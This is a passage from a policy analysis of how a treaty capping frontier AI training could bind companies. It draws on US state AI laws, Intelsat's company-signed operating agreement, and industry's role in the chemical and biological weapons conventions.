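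SB 53 is the encouraging case, but it passed quickly for reasons that would not apply to a cap. It drew on frameworks that companies had already published, much of the debate had already taken place over a previous bill, and it imposed little burden on the largest developers. California also didn't need the agreement of any foreign government.

### Courts, fines and companies that refuse

The clearest advantage of law over a pledge is that it binds companies that do not want to take part. Meta could decline to sign the Code, but the Act still applies to it. This matters for a restraint agreement because the company that refused to sign would often be the one that everyone else feared most. A legislature can also impose the same limit on all companies at once, so they do not have to agree on it among themselves or seek the antitrust exemption that supporters of a joint slowdown proposed in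 2026.

Laws also let a regulator or attorney general demand documents and bring a case against a company, which can defend itself before a court that neither side controls. The Seoul commitments had no comparable process.

Fines are a weak deterrent, at least in the United States. California's maximum fine for a violation equals about 15 minutes of Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. A company might easily risk that for a decisive lead over its rivals. Several violations would cost more, and the publicity might hurt more than the fine, but a law meant to stop a training run would need larger penalties or the power to shut down the data centre. The EU's percentage fines and its power to remove a model are closer to what restraint would require.

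### Lobbying, borders and home governments

Companies can help weaken a law through lobbying even though they are not parties to it. In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that banned the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The industry campaigned hard against this version. Before signing the bill in December, Governor Kathy Hochul obtained changes that removed the ban, cut the fines by 90% and brought the law close to California's existing one. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, also restricted the release of models, but it was vetoed.

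The part of these bills that most resembles restraint, a restriction on releasing dangerous models, failed in both states. This is the strongest American evidence that companies can defeat a limit without a seat in any negotiation. Bremmer and Suleyman might answer that it would be better to have companies negotiate openly, but a company with a seat would keep its lobbyists and gain a second place to object.

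Anthropic supported SB 53 while other companies resisted regulation, and Illinois revived the audit requirement that had failed in California in 2024. Once a large state makes a practice compulsory, companies that already comply have less reason to oppose it elsewhere and may want their competitors to face the same compliance costs.

Enforcing rules across borders is harder. The EU can keep a model off its market, but it cannot enter a data centre in Texas or Hangzhou to stop a training run. A company willing to forgo European customers could train whatever its home government allowed. The thresholds also differ. The secret run of 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP imagined earlier would exceed the MIRI draft's cap, but it falls below the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk and far below California's threshold.

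A large market's rules can spread to other countries because a company would rather build one product than several. This works for paperwork and safety tests, which a company can do once and reuse everywhere. It works much less well for a cap, because a company that obeyed it in Europe while a rival ignored it in China would lose its position in both places. A treaty would have to apply the cap in both places, and only the governments that control the data centres can do that.

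Most frontier AI companies would be bound through the US government, which has been trying to loosen rules rather than extend them. Bertuzzi reported that the Trump administration accused the European Commission of forcing American companies to sign the EU's AI Code of Practice. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Congress could override those laws, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a proposal to block states from enforcing them for ten years.

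Proposals to make companies direct parties to treaties also depend on the home government. A treaty that an American company signed over Washington's objections would still need American courts to enforce it and American officials to admit inspectors. The signature might make it easier to hold the company to its commitments if the administration later changed its mind, but the administration's consent would still be needed.

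The Council of Europe talks suggest that domestic law may have to come before the treaty. The EU could accept duties for private companies because it was already writing them into the AI Act, while the United States refused them because Congress had passed no such law. Similarly, an American president could more credibly promise China a training cap if Congress had already passed one. Congress would be reluctant to bind American companies first and hope that China followed, but it could pass a cap that took effect only once China had accepted the same limit and allowed inspections.

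## Intelsat: a treaty with a second agreement that companies signed

Intelsat, the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, built and ran the first worldwide system of communications satellites. Governments created it by treaty, and each government either signed a second agreement itself or chose a telecommunications body to sign it. The American signatory was a private company, the Communications Satellite Corporation (Comsat). Comsat accepted duties in its own name towards foreign governments and their post offices, which makes Intelsat the clearest precedent for a linked agreement on AI.

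### Why Washington wanted a company to sign

In 1960 AT&T, which carried almost all international telephone calls from the United States, told the American regulator that it planned its own satellite system. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (Forethought, 2025) explains why officials disliked the plan. AT&T would have served mainly rich countries, while the Kennedy administration wanted to reach developing countries before the Soviet Union did. AT&T was also used to negotiating directly with foreign governments, but the State Department wanted the government to handle such politically important talks.

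Congress therefore created Comsat in 1962. Telephone companies and the general public each got half of the shares and six of the 15 seats on the board, and the president appointed the other three directors. According to COMSAT (1978), the company's mandate was to set up a global commercial system with organisations from other countries as quickly as practicable.

Few other countries had a private company to put forward. Most of the 19 founding signatories listed in Her Majesty's Stationery Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) were governments, ministries and post offices, such as West Germany's Bundespost. Japan chose a company, Kokusai Denshin Denwa. The Philippines also chose a company in 1966, according to *Agreement establishing interim arrangements for the System* (1964).

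### The interim arrangements of 1964

The treaty and the second document, called the Special Agreement, both opened for signature in Washington on 20 August 1964. The treaty could not take effect for a country until that country's signatory had signed the Special Agreement.

Each signatory had a quota, based on expected telephone traffic, that determined its share of the costs and ownership of the satellites and its votes on the committee that ran the system. Comsat had 61%, Britain 8.4%, and France and West Germany 6.1% each. New members would reduce everyone's quota, but together they could take no more than 17%, so Comsat's quota could not fall below 50.6%.

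Comsat needed 12.5 points from other signatories, in addition to its own, to choose the type of satellite, approve budgets or place large contracts. For some urgent matters, the requirement fell to 8.5 points if the committee had not decided within 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5 points, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them for good. Comsat had a veto, because all the other signatories together had only 39 points.

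Comsat also managed the system. It recommended satellites to the committee, chose most contractors and operated the equipment. The other signatories therefore depended on Comsat, their largest partner, for much of the information they needed to supervise it.

### The permanent agreements of 1971

The permanent treaty and its Operating Agreement opened for signature on 20 August 1971 and took effect on 12 February 1973. The text is in the United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981). It divided decisions among three bodies:

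| Body | Who voted | Main powers |
|---|---|---|
| Assembly of Parties | States, with one vote each | Amending the treaty, expelling a state, approving specialised uses of the satellites, and giving advice on general policy and rival systems |
| Meeting of Signatories | Signatories, with one vote each | Amending the Operating Agreement, expelling a signatory, and setting general rules on access and charges |
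| Board of Governors | About 20 governors, with votes weighted by investment | Designing, buying and running the satellites |

Governments kept authority over the questions that concerned them "as sovereign States", but they could only make recommendations on general policy, and the signatories ran the business.

A signatory's investment share was its percentage of all use of the satellites, recalculated every year. A signatory that accounted for 12% of use supplied 12% of the capital, received 12% of the payments to investors and had roughly 12% of the votes on the board. The minimum share was 0.05%.

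No governor could cast more than 40% of the votes, and the others divided any excess equally. An important decision needed either two-thirds of the weighted votes, from at least four governors, or the support of all but three governors, whatever their shares. On a board of 21, 18 small investors could therefore overrule Comsat and two allies. Comsat could no longer veto a decision alone, but with 40% of the votes it could block one if three other governors joined it.

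### When a signatory broke the rules

If a signatory was three months late with a payment, it automatically lost its rights. If it still hadn't paid after another three months, the other signatories could expel it. For other breaches, the board first gave the signatory three months to fix the breach, and could then suspend it and recommend expulsion.

When a signatory left for any reason, its government had to sign the Operating Agreement itself, name a replacement or leave Intelsat. This was an improvement on the 1964 rules, under which a country could lose its membership because its company had not paid a bill. A government could replace its signatory at any time if the new signatory took over the old one's obligations. A signatory could not leave on its own, because its government had to send the withdrawal notice, and sending it counted as consent.

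The agreements provided for arbitration, but who could bring a case depended on who was involved:

- Disputes between states, or between Intelsat and a state, went to compulsory arbitration under the treaty.
- Disputes between signatories, or between Intelsat and a signatory, went to compulsory arbitration under the Operating Agreement.
- A dispute between a state and a signatory could go to arbitration only if both agreed.

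Each side named one arbitrator, and the third came from a panel of legal experts that the states chose. The tribunal's decision was binding. If a signatory was involved, its government had a right to join the case. The treaty left relations between a government and its own signatory to domestic law, so other countries had no say in how the US government supervised Comsat.

### A quick interim deal and a slow permanent one

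The interim agreements were reached two years after the American law of August 1962, and most of the bargaining came at the end. The European governments spent much of 1963 agreeing on a common position. They met the Americans in Rome in February 1964, but the State Department's *Position Paper for the United States Delegation* did not authorise the delegation to negotiate there. The final talks took place in Washington in July, and signing began in August.

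Forethought gives three main reasons for this speed. The United States was in a hurry because it wanted a success in the space race and feared that new undersea cables would take business from satellites. It invited only a few allies, and the Europeans negotiated as a bloc. The parties also postponed their hardest disagreements by promising to negotiate permanent terms later. The Europeans accepted American control temporarily because they expected to have more bargaining power once their own technology had improved.

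The interim treaty set 1 January 1970 as the target for permanent arrangements to take effect, but they took effect more than three years late. The conference opened in February 1969 with nearly 70 members and took 27 months to agree on a text. Abbott Washburn, who led the American delegation for most of that time, said in the COMSAT History Project's *Interview with Abbott Washburn* (1985) that much of that time went to two issues, Comsat's role and satellite systems outside Intelsat.

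The other members wanted an international organisation rather than one run by an American company. The American position, set out in *INTELSAT Conference Issues*, was to keep Comsat as manager at least for the time being and give the assembly of members a minor role. Under the compromise, Comsat kept a contract to manage the system for six more years, but a director general had to take office by the end of 1976 and supervise Comsat's work. After the contract ended, Intelsat would still contract out as much technical work as practicable, which gave Comsat a chance of further business.

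Comsat took part in these talks through the American delegation, which included several Comsat staff. Washburn remembered the company's chief representative, John Johnson, as a hard negotiator who accepted defeat once the delegation had decided against him. The delegation settled most of its disagreements internally. A few went to a senior State Department official, and one went to the White House. The government could also direct how Comsat acted as a signatory. Before the conference, one American official recommended instructing Comsat to vote against a European plan for a regional system.

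The argument over such systems is especially relevant to AI because it concerned the closest thing Intelsat had to a restraint. The United States wanted a single global system, while European governments wanted to be free to launch their own satellites. Under the final text, a country planning a separate international system had to consult the Assembly, which would judge whether the system would do Intelsat "significant economic harm". The negotiators debated at length whether to punish a country that ignored the Assembly, and decided against it. A State Department document also discusses whether a favourable recommendation that failed to win two-thirds of the Assembly's votes would count as an unfavourable one.

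Ratification took another year and a half. The treaty had to take effect within 18 months of opening for signature or not at all. At least 15 governments finished ratifying it in December 1972, and it took effect eight days before the deadline. The deadline probably helped. The Council of Europe's AI convention, which has no such deadline, has had one ratification in two years.

Little evidence suggests that requiring a second signature slowed either deal. Both times, the treaty and the companies' agreement opened for signature together, and a government could sign the second itself if its chosen company refused. Much of the later delay came from the privileges that Comsat had gained in 1964. The interim treaty also stayed in force until its replacement was ready, so Comsat kept its majority as long as the talks continued. A temporary AI agreement would create the same problem if its terms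 favoured one side and did not expire.

### Why it ended in privatisation

Intelsat had almost no competition in international satellite communications for more than a decade. Domestic systems appeared in the 1970s and regional ones in the 1980s. In 1984 President Reagan allowed American companies to compete with Intelsat internationally, and the regulator approved several private systems the next year. Washburn noted that the United States could go ahead even if the other members found that these systems would harm Intelsat, because the treaty provided no sanctions. Fibre-optic cables then took much of Intelsat's telephone business.

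Competition hurt Intelsat especially badly because it had to charge every customer the same rate for the same service. When it cut prices to keep customers in rich countries, it also had to cut them in poor countries, where it had few competitors and could have charged much more. Forethought argues that rich countries stopped supporting the arrangement, and that the end of the Cold War removed much of Washington's political reason for supporting it. In 2001 Intelsat became a private company. The states kept a smaller treaty body, which the *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization* calls ITSO.

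The two-document structure lasted for 37 years, and Comsat accepted a large loss of power in 1971 without leaving, so privatisation does not show that letting companies sign was a mistake. But members stayed partly because they had few alternatives, and the structure had no way to keep them once better ones appeared.

### What a limit on AI could borrow

Expulsion from Intelsat was a serious penalty because the signatory lost its part in running the system and its returns as an investor. An AI company that wanted to train a larger model might welcome expulsion from a restraint agreement. The penalty would work only if the company also lost something it needed. Under the MIRI draft, for example, states would normally refuse to sell chips to countries outside the treaty. Governments could apply the same rule to companies, so that one expelled from the linked agreement could no longer buy advanced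 chips.

Forethought proposes another way to provide a benefit, through an Intelsat-style project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) whose members would share the returns. It defines AGI as AI that matches the most capable humans at essentially all economically relevant cognitive tasks. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* argues that the project would need a monopoly on developing AGI to achieve most of the gains. That monopoly would restrain every company outside the project, so governments would still have to find and stop private training runs. Intelsat's history offers little help with that, since its members refused to make even their rule on competing satellites binding.

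The signatories are a second problem for the analogy. Most were arms of their governments, and an act of Congress created Comsat. The government did not create Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, and they compete with one another. Intelsat allowed one signatory per country, whereas an AI agreement would need several American ones. The US government could have replaced Comsat with another body that paid the same bills, but it could replace OpenAI with a body that controlled OpenAI's data centres only if it had the legal power to take them over. The duty to step in for a failed signatory would therefore require national legislation first.

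China might find the structure easier to use. Intersputnik, the Soviet-led rival to Intelsat, adopted it too. Under its *Establishment Agreement*, member governments appoint telecommunications bodies to sign a separate operating agreement. Beijing could appoint its AI companies or a state body, although an American negotiator might reasonably treat either as the Chinese government itself.

Intelsat's voting system would be a poor model for a restraint agreement. Weighting votes by use made sense when the largest users also paid the most, but here it would give the most votes to the companies with the most to lose from a strict limit. If votes were allocated by computing power, the American side would have about 70% of them, and even a 40% cap would leave it close to a veto. Comsat's years as Intelsat's manager also suggest that a leading company should not run the inspections for everyone.

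The division of work between states and signatories is more useful. Governments could set the cap on training and decide when to change it. Companies and the technical body could settle how to count computing, protect trade secrets and admit inspectors. The technical body could take a company to compulsory arbitration. But if the drafters copied Intelsat's rules, China could take an American company to arbitration only if the company agreed. Otherwise, China would have to complain to the technical body or to the US government.

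Intelsat's withdrawal rule would be worth copying almost unchanged. An American company could leave the linked agreement only with the consent of the US government, which would then have to meet its obligations another way. This would greatly reduce the risk that a company signs while restraint suits it and leaves when it sees a chance to get ahead.

An AI agreement would need much faster remedies than Intelsat's. Intelsat could wait three months for a late payment, and its accounts would show whether the money had arrived. Appointing arbitrators could take about 100 days. The secret training run imagined earlier would take only eight weeks, and inspectors might not know about it until it had finished. The technical body would need the power to order an immediate halt, with arbitration afterwards, and the company's home government would have to be ready to enforce the order.

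## Chemical and biological weapons: industry in arms control talks

Arms control can require companies to let foreign inspectors into their plants, nearly all of which do only legitimate work. This is less attractive to companies than running a business together, as Intelsat's signatories did. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), which opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in 1997, subjects commercial chemical plants to such inspections. The chemical industry helped to design them and lobbied for the treaty. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972 has no inspections, and between 1995 and 2001 governments tried to add some through a protocol. The American drug industry objected to the protocol's routine visits, and the United States rejected the text in July 2001.

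No company could be a party to either agreement. The Office of Technology Assessment's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a study written for the US Congress, explains that the CWC binds governments, which must then pass laws to bind companies. For many plants, a "facility agreement" sets the ground rules for inspection, but it too is a contract between the government and the treaty's inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Under the law that American officials planned in 1997, a plant's owner could help prepare for the talks on its facility agreement and sit in on them, but would not sign the agreement.

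### Why chemical makers wanted a treaty

Part of the American chemical industry made poison gas in the First World War and then lobbied successfully against Senate approval of the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of such weapons. Public anger over napalm and Agent Orange in Vietnam later persuaded the large companies that military work could ruin their reputations.

In 1978 the Chemical Manufacturers Association (CMA), whose members owned more than 90% of American production capacity, began to support a worldwide ban on chemical weapons. Its members no longer made these weapons, so a ban would cost them no sales. They also expected that opposing a ban would look terrible, and they preferred to help write the rules rather than be handed finished ones.

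The rules were difficult to write because ordinary products and weapons share ingredients. Thiodiglycol, a solvent in ballpoint pen ink, can be turned into mustard agent in one step. The negotiators had to decide which chemicals to monitor and above what quantities, and company chemists knew far more about this than diplomats did. A group of senior executives from ten large companies met regularly with American officials to advise them.

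The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules, and a fourth group for other organic chemicals. Joe Biden, then the senior Democrat on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, credited the industry with helping to set thresholds that spared most businesses. He gave the numbers of American sites in a hearing recorded in the committee's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997).

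| Chemicals | Yearly amount that a company must report | American sites affected | Exports to countries outside the treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: weapons agents and their final ingredients | 100 grams | 11 | Banned |
| Schedule 2: key ingredients with limited commercial use | 1 tonne for most | Fewer than 35 | Banned after three years |
| Schedule 3: ingredients with wide commercial use | 30 tonnes | About 100 | Only with a certificate of peaceful use |
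| Other organic chemicals | 200 tonnes, or 30 if they contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | Up to 1,800 companies | No limit |

The companies worried most about trade secrets, since OPCW inspection teams could include people from competitor nations. The treaty lets a plant cover sensitive equipment, and it limits a routine inspection of a Schedule 3 plant to 24 hours. Governments can also reject individual inspectors in advance. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that inspections might add only slightly to the risk of industrial espionage, because a determined competitor already had many other ways to steal secrets.

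### Canberra, the trial inspections and an unexpected offer

In September 1989 Australia brought about 400 diplomats and industry representatives to a conference in Canberra. Companies responsible for around 95% of the world's chemical production took part, and their trade associations promised in a statement to work with governments for a ban on chemical weapons. The Los Angeles Times' *Chemical Makers Back Effort on Arms* reported that producers had previously disagreed about inspections, and that American, European, Japanese and Australian companies had spent months negotiating the statement among themselves. Developing countries were the last to agree, because they feared a ban would hold back their economies.

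The Canberra statement was only a pledge, but it led an international industry forum to begin meeting regularly in Geneva, where the treaty talks took place. The forum was more useful than the pledge because it gave the negotiators practical advice on inspecting plants.

Governments were also testing inspections on real plants. The Conference on Disarmament (1989), the Geneva body that negotiated the treaty, published West Germany's report on a February 1989 trial at a factory that made several products, including a Schedule 2 chemical. By June, enough countries had run trials for a joint summary, the UN's *National trial inspections* (1989). The CMA tested the record-keeping and inspection rules itself, and told senators in 1997 that it had found the rules manageable.

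In June 1991 the Chemical Manufacturers Association (CMA) and its foreign counterparts asked for more inspections than governments were planning. The draft Chemical Weapons Convention focused inspections on plants that made listed chemicals, most of which were in Western countries. The associations proposed random inspections of every plant in the world that was capable of making weapons agents or their ingredients. Under this proposal, any one plant would rarely be inspected, the associations' members would share the burden with foreign competitors, and a government could not safely hide weapons production in an unlisted factory.

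The US government liked the idea at first, then realised it would expose sensitive military sites that handled the same chemicals. It pushed for a narrower definition, as did some developing countries, and the final treaty adopted the idea only in part. On this point the companies would have accepted a stricter treaty than their own government would, but their offer depended on rules they had helped write to protect their secrets.

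### Trade limits as a reason to join

The export limits in the table gave chemical companies a reason to want their own country inside the treaty. Members may not buy Schedule 1 or 2 chemicals from non-members or sell to them. If the United States had stayed out, its allies would have had to restrict trade with American companies that had done nothing wrong. Biden pointed out that American negotiators had insisted on these penalties under Presidents Reagan and Bush to punish other countries that refused to join.

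The industry exported more than $60 billion of chemicals a year, but most of that trade was outside the schedules and would have continued. The CMA had supported a ban since 1978, before the Reagan administration took up the penalties. The trade limits therefore explain how hard the industry lobbied in 1997 better than they explain why it first supported a treaty.

Opponents suspected another commercial motive. The Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* suggested that the CMA's support had to do with the prospect of selling more dangerous chemicals to countries such as Iran. The suspicion had some basis, since the Office of Technology Assessment had written in 1993 that looser export controls between members would give the industry a strong reason to back the treaty. But the Commerce Department told the Senate that controls on Iran and Libya would stay even if both joined,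 and the CMA still supported ratification.

Such penalties work only after enough important trading partners have joined. The CWC needed 65 ratifications to take effect, and when the Senate voted, it was about to take effect with or without the United States. American companies knew the date on which they would be left outside the treaty if the Senate rejected it.

### The Senate fight of 1997

Jesse Helms, the Republican who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, opposed the treaty and attacked the industry's claim to speak for business. He said the CMA had 191 members, while the treaty would affect at least 3,000 companies and perhaps 8,000. He also quoted Donald Rumsfeld, a former defence secretary, who had argued that large companies cope easily with regulation and that this ability helps keep smaller competitors out of their markets.

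Frederick Webber, the CMA's president, answered that only about 200 American sites would face both reporting and inspection, and that most of them belonged to CMA members. A third of those members had sales below $100 million. Webber also presented a letter of support from the association's board. One signer was the vice chairman of Sterling Chemicals. At the same hearing, a witness against the treaty submitted a letter from Sterling's chief executive. The association's support evidently did not mean that every member company supported the treaty, or even that everyone in one company did.

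Inspectors' powers were the other large issue. Helms feared that foreign officials would search American businesses without a warrant. Shortly before the vote, Clinton (1997) announced an agreement to require a warrant for any search without the company's consent. The Senate also attached a condition to protect advanced biotechnology. In the *Letter to Congressional Leaders Reporting a Certification Required by the Ratification Resolution* (Clinton, 1997), the president certified that the treaty met this condition.

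The Senate approved the treaty on 24 April 1997 by 74 votes to 26, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) Ratification* (1997). It would have failed if eight of its supporters had voted no. The industry's support may well have decided such a close vote, because senators worried about the effect on business could hear from the businesses most affected that the costs were acceptable. If the CMA had opposed the treaty, Helms would have had a much stronger case against it.

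### A protocol for biology

The BWC bans biological weapons but assigns no one to check compliance. In 1991 many of its members wanted to negotiate inspections. The United States blocked the negotiations, arguing that no international system could verify compliance, and agreed only to a technical study. Government experts met four times in 1992 and 1993 and examined 21 possible measures, from satellite surveillance to medical examinations. The Clinton administration also doubted that compliance could be verified but thought more openness could still deter violations. With American support, a conference in September 1994 set up the Ad Hoc Group to negotiate a protocol.

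Under the draft, countries would declare their most relevant sites, an international body would visit some of them, any member could ask for an investigation of a suspected violation, and a small permanent organisation would run the system. *The Strengthened BTWC Protocol*, by Dando, describes the July 1998 version. Depending on options that governments had not yet settled, a company might have to declare a plant because it made vaccines, worked with listed germs or toxins, or used large fermenters (tanks for growing microbes). The draft exempted makers of food, soap and cosmetics.

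*Visits* (Pearson, 1999) reports a suggestion from that year for about 140 visits of all kinds annually worldwide. Dando estimated that between 1,600 and 3,200 sites would need to be declared. Even if every visit had gone to a declared site, each site would have been visited less than once every ten years on average.

The American drug companies' association, the Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America (PhRMA), still objected. Its members feared the loss of confidential information, unwarranted damage to their reputations and expensive new regulation. PhRMA had joined the CMA in asking the Senate to approve the CWC, so it did not oppose arms control as such, but it had more to lose from this version.

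Drug makers can't protect their trade secrets from inspectors by covering equipment as easily as chemical makers can. The size of a plant can reveal how large a market the company expects, and the layout of its equipment can show how it keeps costs down. If managers hid all of this, inspectors might suspect them of hiding a weapon.

The commercial incentives were weaker too. Britain, which strongly supported the protocol, ruled out limits on exports of equipment and materials. It wanted countries only to report certain transfers afterwards. On those terms, the US government's decision to stay outside the protocol would not have cost an American drug company any sales.

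### What the trial visits found

Several governments tested visits while the talks continued, and Pearson (1997), in *The Necessity for Non-Challenge Visits*, collects the results that they reported in July 1996:

| Trial | Site | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil and Britain | Instituto Butantan, a biomedical institute in São Paulo | A short visit gave inspectors a much better understanding of the site and did no commercial harm. |
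| Australia | A commercial biotechnology company | Production continued normally. Inspectors checked a random selection of records without exposing secrets. |
| Canada | A defence research establishment | The visit was practicable. Comparing different records was the best way to resolve discrepancies. |

These trials are good evidence that inspectors could visit a biological site without seriously damaging its business. The Australian trial is the most relevant to PhRMA's objections, because the site was a private company with production to protect. But governments that favoured visits had organised the trials, and the hosts had agreed to take part. A large American drug company might have been less comfortable with inspectors from a rival's country.

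The trials provide less evidence about whether a visit would detect a violation. The European Union, which wanted visits, conceded in 1996 that a visit was unlikely to find concrete evidence of a weapons programme. It expected visits to work by deterrence, since a government that could not safely use its declared sites would have to build secret ones. The Stimson Center's *The Pivotal Importance of a Technically Sound BWC Monitoring Protocol* argued for many more field trials before governments finished the text, and asked the American drug and biotechnology industries to take part. The researcher Amy Smithson later disputed official claims that monitoring commercial sites would be futile, in the BioWeapons Prevention Project's *Civil society preparations for the 7th BWC Review Conference 2011* (2011).

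### The American rejection

In March 2001 the chairman of the talks, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, issued a compromise text. The new Bush administration was reviewing its policy and three months later had still not announced a position, Brugger reported in *U.S. BWC Protocol Policy Still Unclear With Talks Short on Time*. On 25 July the chief American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other delegations that the United States could not support the text and that no changes would fix it.

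International Information Programs' *U.S. Says Biological Weapons Protocol Would Not Achieve its Objectives* (2001) prints Mahley's statement, much of which compares biology with chemistry. Chemical weapons ingredients are toxic and corrosive, and economics confines their production to a limited number of plants with recognisable equipment. Inspectors can visit these plants regularly, and an undeclared plant is suspicious in itself. But almost any sizeable biological site could be diverted to weapons work. Mahley put the number of potentially relevant sites in the United States alone in the thousands or tens of thousands, and said it changed constantly.

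Mahley's figure is much higher than Dando's tens of declared sites per country because Mahley counted every place where someone could make a weapon, while Dando counted only those that the draft would have required a government to declare. Mahley's strongest argument was that a government that wanted to cheat could use one of the thousands of sites it didn't have to declare. Supporters answered that secret sites are expensive and risky, and that investigations on request would cover them.

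The talks collapsed soon afterwards (Whitehair and Brugger, *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*). *BWC Conference Suspended After Controversial End* (Brugger) reports that in December the United States proposed ending the negotiating process altogether, which caused such an uproar that the convention's review conference was suspended for a year. The BWC still has no verification system. *BWC confidence-building measures* (Shearer, Potter and colleagues) describes the information that its members exchange instead. In July 2025, fifty years after the convention took effect, *A tale of two anniversaries and the future of biological weapons control* (Zanders, 2025) discussed its future in a newsletter that also compared proposals for an organisation to run it.

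### Why only one set of talks succeeded

The two industries' positions probably do not fully explain why the chemical weapons talks succeeded and the biological weapons talks failed. Mahley's statement repeated PhRMA's concerns about secrets and reputations, but negotiators could have met those concerns by exempting commercial plants from random visits. A 1999 paper from the non-aligned countries, a group of mostly developing states, included an option to limit random visits to biodefence sites and the highest-security laboratories. That would have spared most drug companies, but it would have directed the visits to the places that the United States most wanted to protect.

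The American government ran the largest biodefence programme that any participant had described, and Mahley said that it therefore had the most to lose. A full declaration of such work could show an enemy where American defences were weak. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that American negotiators in the chemical talks often spoke of protecting companies, although protecting national security information was a much greater problem. A government that says its industry cannot accept inspections may be partly protecting its own secrets.

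The difficulty of verifying a ban on biological weapons was a real objection to the protocol. Ward (2004), deputy head of the American delegation until February 2001, points out in *The BWC Protocol* that a single room of equipment could produce enough germs for a devastating attack, and that a government need not keep a stockpile if it can take over a legitimate factory when it wants one. But verification was just as hard in 1995, when the United States was willing to negotiate. The difficulty therefore explains why the protocol offered limited benefits better than it explains why Washington gave up on them in 2001.

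The timing fits the change of administration better. American policy had moved from obstruction to support after the 1992 election, and it moved back after the 2000 election. Mahley, who served under both presidents, said that the objections dated from 1995, and Ward confirms that officials had been divided throughout. The new administration sided with people who already had a case against the protocol. Others in Washington's arms control circles disagreed with them. Leonard, who testified at the same House hearing as Mahley two weeks before the rejection, said that completing the imperfect protocol would improve American security (Mahley 2001, *The Biological Weapons Convention*).

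Ward argues that the talks would have failed anyway. Russia wanted definitions that could have protected an illegal programme. Iran, China, India and Pakistan wanted to weaken national export controls, and in May 2001 a group including three of the four had asked to return to the older draft, with its unresolved disagreements. Under the consensus rule, any of these states could have blocked the result. Pearson, Dando and Sims answer in *The US Statement at the Fifth Review Conference* that in the two days before the American refusal, speakers for more than 50 of the roughly 55 negotiating states had backed Tóth's text as the basis for a final decision. The Arms Control Association thought the text already gave Washington what it wanted on every critical point.

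Both accounts can be true, because a state can accept a text as a basis for decision without accepting the text itself. Ward also writes that China and some non-aligned states had challenged the chairman's text at the end of the chemical talks, won some concessions and then let the treaty through. Without the American refusal, they might have done so again, though Ward thought they were much more dissatisfied this time.

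The drug industry's opposition would probably have mattered most in the Senate, which the protocol never reached. The Senate approved the CWC with seven votes to spare after the affected industry lobbied for it. A weaker agreement that PhRMA opposed would have struggled to get the 67 votes it needed, and Mahley mentioned ratification as one of the reasons for stopping.

### How long each stage took

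| Stage | Chemical weapons | Biological protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Separate technical study | None | Spring 1992 to September 1993, about 18 months |
| Negotiating the text | Early 1970s to September 1992, about 20 years | January 1995 to July 2001, six and a half years, without agreement |
| Signature to entry into force | January 1993 to April 1997, 51 months | Not reached |
| Entry into force to the first inspection of an American commercial plant | April 1997 to May 2000, about three years | Not reached |

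The Chemical Manufacturers Association (CMA) supported the chemical weapons talks for 14 years before they produced a treaty, and the talks made little progress for most of that time. Negotiators finished the text three years after the Canberra conference, but the Office of Technology Assessment attributes the faster pace mainly to the end of the Cold War, Iraq's use of gas against Iran, and the Gulf War of 1991. Industry advice could help governments finish a treaty they already wanted, but it could not persuade them to seek one.

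The later stages were also slow, despite industry support. Congress did not pass the law applying the treaty to American companies until October 1998, 18 months after the Senate vote, and the regulations took another year. The first inspection of an American commercial plant came more than seven years after the treaty was signed, although the companies had helped write the inspection rules and were asking for the law. An AI agreement could be delayed as long even if every frontier company supported it.

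### Where AI resembles chemistry, and where biology

| Fact about frontier AI | Closer case | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The largest training runs need very large data centres | Chemical | There are few such sites, and an undeclared one would be suspicious in itself. |
| One company makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips | Chemical | Members could refuse to supply countries outside the agreement. |
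| The same chips train new models and run existing ones | Biological | A permitted site could switch to forbidden work without new equipment. |
| A training method can be worth a great deal and take minutes to explain | Biological | An inspector could carry it away without copying anything. |
| Models and logs are files | Biological | People can move or delete them quickly, and they leave no chemical residue for inspectors to sample. |

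Chips are currently suited to inspection, so an agreement that counted them and measured their use could borrow a good deal from the CWC, including thresholds, declarations, short inspections and agreements for individual facilities. Limits on research would be more like limits on biological weapons, because a small team could break them almost anywhere and inspectors would need to see a company's most valuable ideas.

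AI could also move from one case to the other. Roughly seven years passed between the CWC's signing and the first inspection of an American plant. If algorithms kept improving for that long at the rate Scher and colleagues estimate, a training run equivalent to one at their 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP cap would need less than a two-thousandth of the computing. Sixteen H100 chips could do it in about eight hours. Inspectors would then face Mahley's problem of too many possible sites.

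Trade limits like the CWC's would be harder to impose on the United States than on any other country. In 1997 American companies feared that a treaty U.S. allies had already joined would shut them out of trade. Taiwan and the other countries that supply chips and chip-making equipment could in principle threaten American AI companies in the same way, but they depend on American protection and would hesitate. For most other countries, losing access to chips would be a more severe penalty than any in the CWC.

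The chemical and drug industries had less to give up than AI companies would. Chemical companies no longer made the weapons that the CWC banned, and drug companies had no biological weapons business. PhRMA objected only to site visits. Under a cap on training, a frontier company would have to admit inspectors and would also be barred from making its next product, so governments should expect more resistance than either treaty met. The military would also have reason to resist if the same data centres ran classified work.

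Governments and companies could start trial inspections of data centres long before they agreed on a treaty, as West Germany did at a chemical plant in 1989. A useful trial would test whether inspectors could detect a violation, as well as whether the company could tolerate the visit. One team could hide an unauthorised training run among the company's normal work, and another could try to find it while following the proposed rules for protecting secrets.

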